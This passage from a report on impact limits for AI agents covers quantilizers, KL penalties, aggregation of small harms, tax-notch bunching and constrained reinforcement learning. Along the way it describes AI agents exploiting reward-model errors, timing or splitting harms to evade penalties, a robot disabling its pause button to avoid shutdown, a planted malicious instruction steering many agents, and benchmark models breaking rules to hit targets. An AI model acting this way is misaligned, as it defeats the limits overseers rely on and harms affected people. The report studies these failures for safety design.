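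The guarantee also requires a limit on how large the harms and benefits that the goal leaves out can be. Carey shows that if an action could be enormously better or enormously worse than its score suggests, no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guarantee, while plain imitation still does. The average hidden harm under the trusted distribution could be small only because huge hidden benefits cancel huge hidden harms, and the quantilizer might select the harmful actions.

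According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. To see one way this can happen, suppose that a disaster requires six risky choices in a row, and that a person makes each of them one time in ten. The person causes the disaster once in a million tries. If the risky option always scores highest, a 0.1-quantilizer that makes the choices one at a time will take it every time and cause the disaster. If designers instead apply the quantilizer once, to the whole plan, the chance of disaster is at most one in 100,000. For a long-running agent, though, it is difficult to say what the whole plan is.

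A quantilizer's safety also depends on which actions its trusted distribution makes likely. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends his results on power-seeking to some quantilizers. He conjectures that the results hold whenever the trusted distribution gives each option in the larger set at least as much probability as any option in the smaller one. If he is right, a quantilizer would still tend to avoid shutdown when its trusted distribution makes every way of staying active at least as likely as shutting down. The protection against power-seeking comes from people rarely seizing power, and random sampling alone doesn't provide it.

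### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers of language models already use a related method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model trains to score well on those predictions. To keep it from exploiting mistakes in the reward model, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original, or base, model. In effect this is a graded penalty, with the base model's behaviour as the baseline and a quantity called KL divergence as the impact measure:

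KL = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / D(a))

P(a) is the probability that the trained model gives answer a, and D(a) is the probability that the base model gives it. KL divergence is the average of log(P(a)/D(a)) over answers sampled from the trained model.

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare answer becomes far more common. If training raises the probability of one answer from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, that answer becomes a billion times as common, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. A 0.01-quantilizer has a much larger divergence from the base model, log 100 or about 4.6, but it can't make that answer more than 100 times as common.

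In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into an answer's true usefulness and the reward model's error. They showed that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and being no more useful than it is.

The proof works by increasing the probability of answers whose error is above a very high level t, until they make up about c/t of the model's output. Each of these errors is at least t, so together they raise the average reward by about c or more. For the heavy-tailed distribution in the earlier table, rescaled so that its errors are of ordinary size, taking c = 1 and t = 1,000 raises the average by at least 1 with a KL divergence of about 0.013. A higher t requires even less divergence. If the errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising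 the average error by 1 requires a divergence of at least 0.5.

They also considered a hard limit on KL divergence, and expect that with heavy-tailed errors, a model at that limit would probably be about as useful as the base model. Once the proxy reward is large, the model gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good, so it uses the divergence it is allowed on exploits and lets quality fall. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of usefulness, loosening the penalty makes the model more useful without limit.

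Quantilizers do no better with heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also analysed an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among all answers whose proxy reward is above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average usefulness of the chosen answers returns to the average for all answers, since almost all the answers that pass do so because of a large error. The bound on harm still holds, but it loosens as q shrinks, so a very selective quantilizer takes on more risk without choosing more useful answers.

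Kwa and colleagues examined which kind of error reward models have, using two open models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the units of text that these models process, and 16,000 sequences that a chat model had written. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with an unusually high reward. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They note that a better search might find worse cases. The results from these two small models also may not hold for larger or newer ones.

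Light tails aren't enough by themselves. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Leo Gao and two co-authors, which found overoptimization in learned reward models. Beyond some point, the trained model's proxy reward kept improving while its real performance got worse. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors weren't independent of usefulness. In their illustration, the usefulness of answers follows a bell curve around zero, and only answers with usefulness between −1 and 1 have any error, with a standard deviation of 2. However high a total reward the agent demands, it will almost always get answers with usefulness no greater than 1, because errors of the required size are much more common than answers of the required quality.

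The same could happen with an impact measure learned from examples. If its errors are largest on unusual plans, and unusual plans are more often harmful, an agent searching for low measured impact will end up with harmful plans faster than the calculation with independent errors suggests.

Designers can rule out the unlimited version of the problem by capping the reward, since a bounded reward can't have heavy tails. This has a drawback when the real stakes are large. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both were beyond the cap.

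### Soft maximization

An agent can also search less hard by choosing better plans more often without always choosing the best. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, combine this with a different goal. Their robot tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, whereas AUP limits changes in the agent's own ability. They worry that their measure of human power leaves out something important, and that a robot maximizing it would drive the missing part to an extreme. The robot therefore chooses each action with a probability proportional to

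(−Q)^(−β)

Q is the action's long-term value, which is always negative here, so values closer to zero are better. β controls how strongly the robot prefers better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best action. The experiment uses β = 5, which makes an action worth −1 32 times as likely as one worth −2.

Softness gives only mild protection against a plan that fools the measure. If such a plan seems worth −0.5 and the honest alternative is worth −1, the robot picks the misleading plan about 97% of the time. There is also no trusted distribution, so the result depends on how many options the robot has. The robot usually picks a good action worth −1 over a single bad action worth −2, but against a thousand such bad actions it picks the good one only about 3% of the time. Increasing β fixes this but brings back the hard search that softness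 was meant to avoid.

In the experiment, a robot shared a small gridworld with one simulated person, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without anyone specifying the person's goal. But the paper's main text doesn't compare this robot with one that maximizes the same objective outright, and a world this small probably contains no plan that could fool the measure. The experiment therefore leaves untested whether the softness makes the robot safer.

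Heitzig and Potham's analysis of simple situations also shows how much an agent's behavior depends on its objective. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button will generally leave only the pause button working, because being destroyed would permanently end its ability to help. If it considers itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach, and for tests in large environments with real people.

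## Small harms that add up

A quantilizer that makes six risky choices one at a time can cause a disaster that none of the choices would cause alone. Impact limits have a similar weakness. If catastrophe begins at an impact of 100, a thousand agents that are each allowed 1 unit can reach a total of 1,000 without any of them exceeding its limit.

How easily this happens depends on what the limit covers. The table assumes that impacts simply add up and never fade.

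| What the limit covers | Limit | How agents can use it repeatedly | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | One agent takes 1,000 actions | 1,000 |
| One plan | 90 | One agent carries out two plans | 180 |
| One period | 10 a year | One agent works for 11 years | 110 |
| One system | 1 in its lifetime | The designers run 1,000 agents | 1,000 |

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company whose purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure a day. A supplier's price alert made buying look sensible to every agent at once. With ten agents, the company stayed safe. With 50, its exposure averaged 2.4 times what it could tolerate, and with 1,000 it reached 48 times, although every order was within the $50,000 limit.

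The simulation assumes that agents react alike to the same news. To check this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, a single malicious instruction planted in a shared resource produced the same outside effect in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents were working on different tasks.

Some definitions of catastrophe leave out harm that builds up like this. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Toby Ord, whose definition resembles Turner's, as limiting the word to a single decisive event and excluding "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Designers who look only for decisive events could set a limit that prevents every one and still end up at 1,000.

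### Splitting a plan into smaller steps

Turner's 2018 design for AUP deals with the first two rows of the table because it adds up an agent's penalties and counts past ones against new plans. Splitting an action into smaller steps doesn't lower the total.

To see why, take one auxiliary goal and three numbers:

- v₀ is how well the agent could achieve the goal after doing nothing.
- v₁ is how well it could achieve the goal after half the action, followed by waiting.
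- v₂ is how well it could achieve the goal after the whole action.

Taking the action in one go costs |v₂ − v₀|. Taking it in two halves costs |v₁ − v₀| for the first and |v₂ − v₁| for the second, because the design compares each step with stopping just before it. The triangle inequality says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

|v₂ − v₀| ≤ |v₁ − v₀| + |v₂ − v₁|

The same holds for every auxiliary goal, and therefore for their average. Raising the agent's ability from 0.2 to 0.8 adds a total penalty of 0.6, whether it happens in one step or in 60 steps of 0.01.

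Smaller steps can make the total larger, though. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the comparison assumes the agent will be idle after each action, it ignores a jumping agent's ability to land. Some harmless plans pass through a stage that would be harmful if the agent stopped there, and the sum includes that hypothetical harm.

The argument also depends on exact estimates. Suppose a program rounds each difference to the nearest 0.01. A step that changes the agent's ability by 0.004 then incurs no penalty, so 150 such steps can raise it from 0.2 to 0.8 without any penalty. A strong optimizer would have a reason to look for such small steps. Designers could catch this by occasionally comparing the present with a much earlier baseline, but a long comparison brings back the incentive to offset, as when the agent returns the vase to the conveyor belt.

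### When the count starts again

Turner's total resets at the end of each 100-year period, which he calls an epoch. If the allowance is worth 90 units, the agent can use 90 in year 99 and another 90 in year 101, for a combined impact of 180, well past the catastrophe threshold.

The end of the epoch also affects which harms the penalty covers. Part of the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve after the epoch, up to some horizon. Suppose the epoch lasts 100 years and the horizon is year 200, and the agent has to dispose of toxic waste in drums that leak after 150 years. If it buries them in year 1, they leak in year 151, and the penalty can include the damage. If it waits until year 99, they leak in year 249, and the damage falls outside the penalty. Turner listed this as a flaw in his design and asked how far agents would put off actions with long-term effects.

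He also described agents that deliberately delay their impact until after the epoch, and hoped that his check against actions that don't advance the main goal would catch them. The check would probably catch a device whose only purpose is delay. But burying waste in cheap drums saves money, so it does advance the goal of an agent that maximizes profit.

Making the epoch endless isn't an easy fix. Turner expected this would probably shrink the long-term impact unit, the paperclip-sized measure used to set the allowance, to zero, and the agent would then refuse to act. He also considered an agent that always plans over the next 100 years, but thought it would judge the same plan differently as time passed. Finally, he suggested that people promise to switch off any agent that does nothing for a long time and then starts acting again, though he wasn't sure how far to trust this.

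### Agents that share a threshold

AUP totals penalties separately for each agent. It should penalize an agent that builds a successor for what the successor does, unless the agent finds a trick like Armstrong's to avoid this. But it doesn't penalize an agent for what other people's agents do.

Suppose a thousand small factories stand along the valley's river instead of one large one, and each has an agent that diverts 0.004 units of the town's water. Each agent compares the world in which it diverts the water with the world in which it doesn't, and finds a difference of only 0.004 because the other 999 diversions are the same in both worlds. Together the agents take all 4 units, and the town has no water.

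If the designers knew there would be a thousand agents, they could divide the old limit of 3 units among them, allowing each 0.003. Often nobody knows this number. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studies agents that decide independently whether to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there are. More sophisticated agents can do better or worse than simple ones, depending on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents. Designers could work out that ratio before releasing the agents, but only if they control how many there are.

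Dividing a total among agents doesn't help when each agent's impact on its own is zero. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that move large shelves. One robot in a narrow corridor does no harm, but several at once can block the corridor for the people who work there. The robots' separate impacts add up to zero, so somebody has to measure their joint effect.

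In their method, a central monitor does this and divides the penalty according to how much each robot could have reduced it by acting differently. Suppose the joint penalty is 10, the maximum. One robot could have cut it to 2, and another only to 8. Their formula gives the first robot a penalty of about 6 and the second about 4. The method requires a monitor that can already identify harmful joint outcomes. The robots also put their assigned tasks first and reduce side effects only as far as those tasks allow, so the method doesn't set a hard limit on harm.

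### Whether an imperceptible harm counts

The owner of each small factory could argue that 0.004 units of water made no difference to anyone. Shrader-Frechette (1987) reports that the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called it a mistake to think that imperceptible effects can't make an act wrong.

Parfit's best-known example involves a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the version given by McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, each torturer at first gives one victim a thousand tiny electric shocks, which together cause agony. Later, each torturer instead gives every victim a single shock that nobody can feel. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer causes anyone perceptible pain. Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as before, either because each of them adds a little to the pain of a thousand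 people, which makes a large total, or because of what they do together.

The main reply is the no-difference argument. If a victim can't tell 500 shocks from 501, then one more shock doesn't make the victim worse off, and an act that is certain to make nobody worse off is permissible.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, shows that these two premises can't both be true. He imagines a machine with power levels from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is horrible, and compares two lotteries for the victim. The first picks a level from 0 to 999 at random, and the second gives whatever level the first would have given, plus one. If one extra level never makes the victim worse off, the second lottery is no worse than the first whichever level is picked, so it is permissible to choose it for the victim. But both lotteries give the same chance of every level from 1 to 999. The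 only difference is that the first has a one-in-a-thousand chance of no pain, while the second has the same chance of the worst pain. The second lottery is clearly worse, so at least one of the premises is false.

This argument doesn't show which shock does the harm, but designers don't need to know that. The program that rounds differences treats a step as harmless when its own effect is too small to notice, and the argument is enough reason not to do that.

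*parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) discusses Parfit's related point about choices that people face repeatedly. Suppose we always prefer to give one person an extra year of life over giving any number of other people an extra minute each. If each of a million people gets the year once, everyone gains a year but gives up 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years. Everyone is worse off, although each choice seemed reasonable.

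McMahan thinks that the total amount of pain alone doesn't explain how wrong the harmless torturers' acts are. He compares them with a thousand people who each give a tiny shock to a thousand victims of their own, so that a million people each feel one shock. He assumes for the comparison that a single shock is just perceptible, and that each of these people causes as much pain as a harmless torturer does. But what they do is less serious, because no victim suffers agony. For McMahan, it matters how great a harm each act contributes to. A single total for the whole valley would treat 4 units taken from one town the same as 4 units taken from a hundred towns combined, so designers would also need a separate total for each town.

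### Harms of different kinds

A single total also requires a common unit, and Mohammadi notes that money, lost data, interrupted services and legal trouble may not have one. He suggests a separate budget for each, but a strong optimizer would then have a reason to use up every budget. Suppose a town could survive losing most of its water, electricity or hospital beds, if it lost only one of these. If the limit for each service were set just below the point of disaster, an agent could take most of all three at once, and the town might not survive.

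AUP avoids this problem by measuring every effect as a change in the agent's ability to achieve goals, but averaging those changes can hide severe harm. With 100 auxiliary goals, making one impossible can receive the same penalty as making each of them 1% harder to achieve. If only that one goal depends on the river, the loss of the river adds little to the penalty.

Harms can also combine in ways that neither adding them up nor setting a separate budget for each would reveal. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of personal details shared with an assistant for different tasks, which may each reveal little but can together reveal a lot. They also describe an assistant that keeps reassuring a user that other people can't be trusted, in replies that each look acceptable alone. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence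 that it happens, and stress that repeated use can also help people.

### Harms that fade

When damage repairs itself, the total ever caused is the wrong thing to limit. Suppose a river clears 20% of its pollution every year, and catastrophe begins when it contains 100 units. An agent that releases 10 units a year will have released 1,000 after a century, but the river will never contain more than 50. A lifetime limit of 90 would stop this agent after nine years, even though it would never cause a catastrophe.

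At 25 units a year, the pollution would eventually approach 125, and it passes 100 in the eighth year. By then the agent has released only 200 units, a fifth of what the slower agent safely releases over a century. Any steady rate up to 20 units a year keeps the river below the threshold.

Designers could instead limit the amount of pollution in the river. If they set that limit at 90, an agent with a use for every unit would release 90 in the first year and 18 in each later year, replacing what the river clears. The river would not recover while the agent ran, and the people who drink from it would live just below the catastrophe threshold.

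Mohammadi's budget allows for recovery in another way. For each purchase, it counts only the loss likely to remain after refunds and other remedies, so a cancelled draft order uses much less of the budget than a signed long-term contract. In Turner's design, past impacts stay in the total until the epoch ends, even if the damage is gone.

### Spending a shared budget

Suppose the designers solve all of these problems and give their agents one budget of 90 that never resets. In Mohammadi's simulation, a shared budget kept the company within its limit in every run of the basic test, and exposure stayed at about 0.48 times the tolerable level for any number of agents. The budget also limited the total when colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. It let through $459,000, while the individual limits let through the full amount.

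A strong optimizer will still use the whole budget if it can, but it will use each unit differently. Suppose an agent has 100 plans to carry out, each plan scores √x / 10 at an impact of x, and the scores add up.

| Rule | Impact of each plan | Total impact | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 90 for each plan | 90 | 9,000 | 95 |
| One budget of 90 for all plans | 0.9 | 90 | 9.5 |

Under the shared budget, any unit of impact the agent uses on one plan is unavailable for the others. This works like a graded penalty of about 0.05 per unit, and the agent stops each plan at an impact of 0.9. Impact now crowds at the end of the budget instead of just below each plan's limit. The shared budget cuts impact by 99% and the score by 90%, and unlike the limit on each plan, it keeps total impact below 100.

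It also gives the agent a reason to split its harm across smaller plans, since 90 units in a single plan would score only 0.95. People may find gradual harm harder to correct than one large accident. Li and colleagues argue that gradual harms get less attention because no single event stands out, their causes are hard to identify, and they take a long time to measure.

The budget's protection also depends on how much it charges for each purchase. In Mohammadi's runs, purchases lost 25% of their value on average, but the budget charged 52%, the loss at the 95th percentile, so the company's actual exposure was only about half the limit even when the agents had used up the budget. When the charges were halved, 32% of runs went over the limit. That rose to 59% when the price alert also cut the share of a purchase's value that the company could recover from 75% to 25%.

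Once the agents had spent the budget, ordinary purchases also stopped until the next period. Having a person approve a limited number of extra purchases brought back 93% of the ordinary ones but added another $75,000 of exposure. Designers with a lifetime budget would face a harder choice, because once their agents reached 90 units, they would have to leave the agents idle or give them a new budget. If the designers renew the budget each time, the lifetime limit becomes a limit per period again, and the second budget takes the total past 100.

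## How people, firms and trained agents behave near limits

The agents in the examples so far spend their entire budgets because the arithmetic assumes that they maximize a score exactly. Real optimizers may be less exact. Nobody has tested a very strong one under an impact limit, but governments set sharp thresholds for incomes, car designs and company sizes, and their records show how many people and firms stop just short of them.

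### Kinks and notches

Tax economists study two kinds of threshold. At a *kink*, the tax rate on each further unit of income changes. If the rate is 10% on income up to 500,000 rupees and 20% on income above that, earning one rupee over the threshold adds 0.2 rupees of tax. At a *notch*, the total tax jumps. If the rate on all income rises from 10% to 12.5% once income passes 500,000 rupees, the same extra rupee adds about 12,500 rupees of tax.

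In this example, a person who earns 500,000 rupees keeps 450,000, but above the notch they would have to earn about 514,300 to keep as much. Anyone who earns between those amounts works more and takes home less than they would at 500,000. Economists call these incomes just above a notch the dominated range. The range would be empty if everybody understood the tax and could adjust their income freely, so the number of people still in it shows how many don't respond.

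A notch resembles a hard limit more closely than a kink does, because crossing the line brings a large penalty and approaching it brings none. A kink resembles the graded penalty with two rates. In both cases, the people who bunch at the line would otherwise have gone further. A notch at 500,000 gives someone whose best income is 300,000 no reason to raise it to 499,999. This matches the earlier condition that an agent uses its whole allowance when loosening the limit would improve its score.

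### How many taxpayers stop at the line

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, searched US tax returns for crowding at kinks, the incomes where the marginal tax rate changes. He found it at the income where people start to owe tax and, only among the self-employed, at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners. He found none at any other kink. A simple model of tax evasion can account for the crowding among the self-employed, who report their own earnings.

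Some of the crowding is probably missing because people don't know where the kinks are. Raj Chetty and his co-authors use the crowding among self-employed people in a US neighbourhood to measure how well its residents know the rules of the Earned Income Tax Credit. In neighbourhoods with more crowding, wage earners also changed their earnings more when the birth of a child changed the credit available to them.

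Notches produce a much stronger response. In *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, Waseem describes a study with Henrik Kleven, published in 2013 as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*. It covers all of the roughly 4 million personal income tax returns filed in Pakistan for 2006 to 2009. Pakistan taxed a person's whole income at a single rate, which rose in steps with income, so every step was a notch. Waseem and Kleven fitted a smooth curve to the number of people reporting each income further from the notch. They used the curve to estimate how many people would have reported each income without the notch, and compared these estimates with the actual numbers.

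| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax for one rupee above 500,000 | 12,500 rupees | 5,000 rupees |
| Extra people just below a notch, as a multiple of the number expected in one narrow band of income | 1.7 to 5.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Share of people in the dominated range who stayed there | 51% to 86% | about 90% |

The crowding is sharp, but most people who could have gained by joining it didn't. Many self-employed people gave up at least 2.5% of their income by staying where they were. Wage earners had less choice, since many have fixed contracts and their employers report their pay to the tax office. Waseem estimates that without such obstacles, the crowding would be two to seven times as large among the self-employed and ten times as large among wage earners.

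Misunderstanding explains part of the inaction. Among self-employed people in the dominated ranges, 15% to 30% had calculated a tax bill that didn't match their income, compared with 5% to 10% of those just below the notches. Some people also missed another threshold in the same tax system. Anyone who got less than half of their income from self-employment paid the lower rates for wage earners. Many people kept their share under 50%, some by a wide margin, but others clustered at exactly 50%, which counted as self-employment, so they paid the higher rates.

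People learn to avoid the dominated ranges. Over the four years, the number in these ranges fell while the number just below the notches rose, and almost everyone who was in a dominated range had left it three years later. Data collected soon after a government sets a threshold therefore understate how many people will eventually crowd just below it.

Estimates of what people would do without obstacles are less certain than counts of people near a limit. McCallum and Seegert (2021) show that standard methods for estimating responsiveness from crowding can be very sensitive to assumptions about unobserved differences between people. Crowding can also occur even if most people there moved only a little. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) found clear crowding among the self-employed at a kink in the Norwegian tax system, but their estimates of how strongly people respond to tax rates in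 general were small.

A 2008 reform in Pakistan allows a direct comparison of notches and kinks. It let wage earners choose a tax schedule with kinks, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) reports that the crowding at the old notches disappeared, while the new kinks sometimes produced a little crowding, but too little to be statistically significant. This is decent evidence that a more gradual charge reduces crowding, but people also had much less money to gain by moving at the kinks, so the shape of the schedule may not be the whole reason.

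### Firms that change the number

Companies in Pakistan also cluster at a threshold, which moved during the period Waseem studied. Most companies had to pay whichever was larger, 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover. The two amounts are equal when profit is 0.5/35, or 1.43%, of turnover, which creates a kink in the tax schedule at that profit rate. The government dropped the turnover tax in 2008, brought it back at 0.5% in 2009 and raised it to 1% in 2010.

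| Year | Turnover tax | Kink, as profit share of turnover | Crowding at the kink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, 2007 and 2009 | 0.5% | 1.43% | 4.44 |
| 2008 | none | none | 0.02 |
| 2010 | 1% | 2.86% | 2.05 |

The crowding, again a multiple of the expected number, disappeared when the line was removed and reappeared where the government drew a new one. This would be hard to explain except as a response to the line.

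The companies had mostly not changed how they did business. Below the kink, their tax depended only on turnover, so inventing costs no longer saved them tax, and they reported higher profits up to the kink. Changes in real output could explain all the crowding only if output were implausibly sensitive to a tax of half a percent. Waseem concludes that taxing turnover instead of profit cut evasion by 60% to 70% of corporate income.

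Crowding in a reported number may therefore be poor evidence about the quantity it is supposed to measure. Likewise, if a thousand agents report an impact of 89.9 under an impact limit of 90, their true impacts could be any size, and some agents may have found it easier to lower the measurement than the damage.

Carmakers, in contrast, changed the product in response to the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which jumps at set levels of fuel economy, called notches. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500, and one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) examined the taxed models from 1991 to 2009. If the tax had no effect, about half of the 249 models within a tenth of a mile per gallon of a notch should have been on each side, but 150 were on the lower-tax side and 99 on the higher-tax side. The probability of at least that many being on the lower-tax side by chance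 is about 0.0007.

If the extra models came from just across the line, about one in five of the cars expected on the more expensive side had moved to the cheaper side. Better-selling models were more likely to be on the cheaper side, since the cost of a redesign is spread over more cars. Makers of very expensive cars that used a lot of fuel responded least, perhaps because their customers don't care about a few hundred dollars.

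Sallee and Slemrod checked that the pattern came from the tax. Light trucks, which the tax exempts, showed no crowding in the same range of fuel economy, and neither did cars efficient enough to escape the tax. They also describe how a manufacturer can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon late in a car's development through changes such as lighter parts, slipperier lubricants or a small spoiler. Some manual cars force the driver to shift from first gear to fourth at certain speeds, and many people believe manufacturers added this feature to reduce the tax.

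The same work gives two real examples of the nearest unblocked strategy. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and a new kind of three-wheeled motorcycle appeared, with long benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. In both countries, people still got most of what the tax was meant to discourage.

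Limits can also discourage useful activity. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees, and firms cluster just below that size. A firm can legally avoid these laws by not hiring a 50th worker. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the laws cost a firm about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The published version estimates the loss to society at 3.4% of GDP when wages are partly inflexible.

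### Clean air and the legal maximum

US air-quality law faced the same objection this report examines. After the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits on the concentration of common pollutants, and each state had to write a plan for meeting them. Where the air was already cleaner than the limit, the EPA required only that the plan keep pollution from rising above it. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued because this would allow industry to pollute clean areas up to the limit.

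In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), a federal court in Washington ordered the EPA to reject state plans that allowed significant deterioration of air quality, relying on the Clean Air Act's stated purpose to "protect and enhance" the nation's air. An appeals court upheld the order. The Supreme Court divided four to four the following year, which left the order in force.

To address this problem, Congress changed the law in 1977. It kept the national limits and added a cap on how much pollution could increase over a baseline, which is roughly the concentration when the first large polluter applies for a permit in the area. For example, it capped increases in the annual average of sulphur dioxide, for which the national limit was then 80 micrograms per cubic metre.

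| Kind of area | Allowed increase | Share of the national limit |
|---|---|---|
| Class I, including large national parks and wilderness areas | 2 | 2.5% |
| Class II, most other clean areas | 20 | 25% |
| Class III, where a state accepts more industry | 40 | 50% |

A Class II valley that starts at 10 can go up to 30, whereas the old rule would have let it reach 80. If it starts at 70, it can only go up to 80, because the national limit also applies.

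The cap on increases is effectively an impact limit, since it compares the world with a baseline and forbids too much change. By itself, it only moves the crowding to a new limit. Factories could still use up the 20 units, and the first to apply could leave nothing for the others. The 1977 law therefore also required every large new source to install the best available pollution controls, taking their cost into account, even when plenty of the allowed increase remains. A factory that could cheaply keep its emissions to 5 units can't emit 20 just because the cap allows it. For an AI, the equivalent would be a hard limit plus a penalty for impact below it.

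The case shows that a court and a legislature found the worry about crowding credible enough to act on. It doesn't show how far industry would have filled the gap, because the law changed first.

### Agents trained with a cost budget

Engineers already train artificial agents under explicit limits, a field called constrained reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In the constrained version, some events also carry a cost, such as a robot bumping into something, and the designers set a budget d:

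maximize J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. J_R is the average reward the policy collects in one attempt at the task, and J_C is the average cost.

A common method turns the budget into a charge and adjusts it during training. The agent learns to maximize J_R − λ · J_C, and after each round of training the program updates λ:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η · (J_C − d))

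The number η sets how quickly λ changes. λ rises when the agent's cost exceeds its budget, d. When the cost is below d, λ falls, which makes costly behaviour more attractive. Training can settle only when the cost equals d, or when λ has fallen to zero because the agent would gain nothing from using the rest of the budget. The method therefore pushes any agent that would gain from more cost towards the limit, even if the agent has no information about the limit.

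It also tends to overshoot, because λ lags behind what the agent has learned. The square-root agent stays at a limit of 90 when λ is about 0.0053. If λ dips 5% below that while it is still adjusting, the agent moves to about 100, the catastrophe threshold.

The standard early test of such methods was Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei published at OpenAI in 2019. Simulated robots had to reach a place, press a button or push a box in a space scattered with hazards. Each unsafe step added 1 to a total, and the limit was an average total of 25 per attempt of 1,000 steps. Agents trained without the limit went far over it. Those trained with an adjustable λ ended up close to 25 but collected much less reward. Another method, constrained policy optimization, is designed to stay within the limit at every update, but its approximations were too rough and it often stayed above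 the limit.

The penalty weight λ is still difficult to adjust. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor et al., 2025) found that results are highly sensitive to λ and that automatic updates make it oscillate during training. An update rule borrowed from industrial control systems reduced the oscillation but needed careful tuning for each task.

These budgets also apply to the average across attempts. An agent that causes 0 units of damage in half of its attempts and 50 in the other half meets a budget of 25 exactly. That is fine for scratched furniture, but if catastrophe began at 40, the agent would cause one in half of its attempts while staying within its budget.

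*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) sets a budget for lost task score instead of for side effects. It deals only with side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as a robot dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. The agent first works out the best score it could get on its task. The designers then set how much of that score it may give up, and the agent reduces side effects as far as it can within that limit.

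If an agent under a hard limit could also give up a set share of its best score to reduce side effects, it would move away from the limit instead of crowding it. With a limit of 90, the square-root agent's best score is about 0.95. Giving up 10% of that score would let it cut its impact from 90 to about 73, and giving up 30% would let it cut its impact to about 44. A strong optimizer would still use its whole allowance, but it would use it to do less damage. This design requires a good measure of side effects, which the agent learns from people's feedback or its own exploration. Designers who wanted a value-agnostic limit would therefore have to accept one that isn't, at least below the catastrophe threshold.

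### Language-model agents with a target to hit

An AI agent built on a language model usually gets its limits through written instructions, such as a spending cap or a rule against skipping a safety check, along with a target to meet. Such an agent can fail by staying just under a limit while doing as much damage as the rule allows, or by breaking the rule. Penalizing smaller harms would help with the first failure, while the second calls for controls that the agent can't override, such as a payment system that refuses large orders.

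Tests so far provide much more evidence about breaking rules than about staying just within them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, published by Miles Li, Benjamin Fung and their co-authors in December 2025, contains 40 workplace scenarios in which an agent's performance depends on a numerical target that is easier to reach by violating a rule. Each scenario has one version in which the agent is ordered to get the result and another in which the only pressure comes from the target. Across 12 language models, violation rates ranged from about 1% to 71%, and most models fell between 30% and 50%. The model with the highest rate was also one of the most capable.

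These results cast doubt on any limit that exists only as an instruction, but they provide little evidence about crowding, because the benchmark counts a run that stays far below a limit and a run that stops one unit short of it as equally obedient. Its designers also built the scenarios to make rule-breaking tempting, so the rates don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

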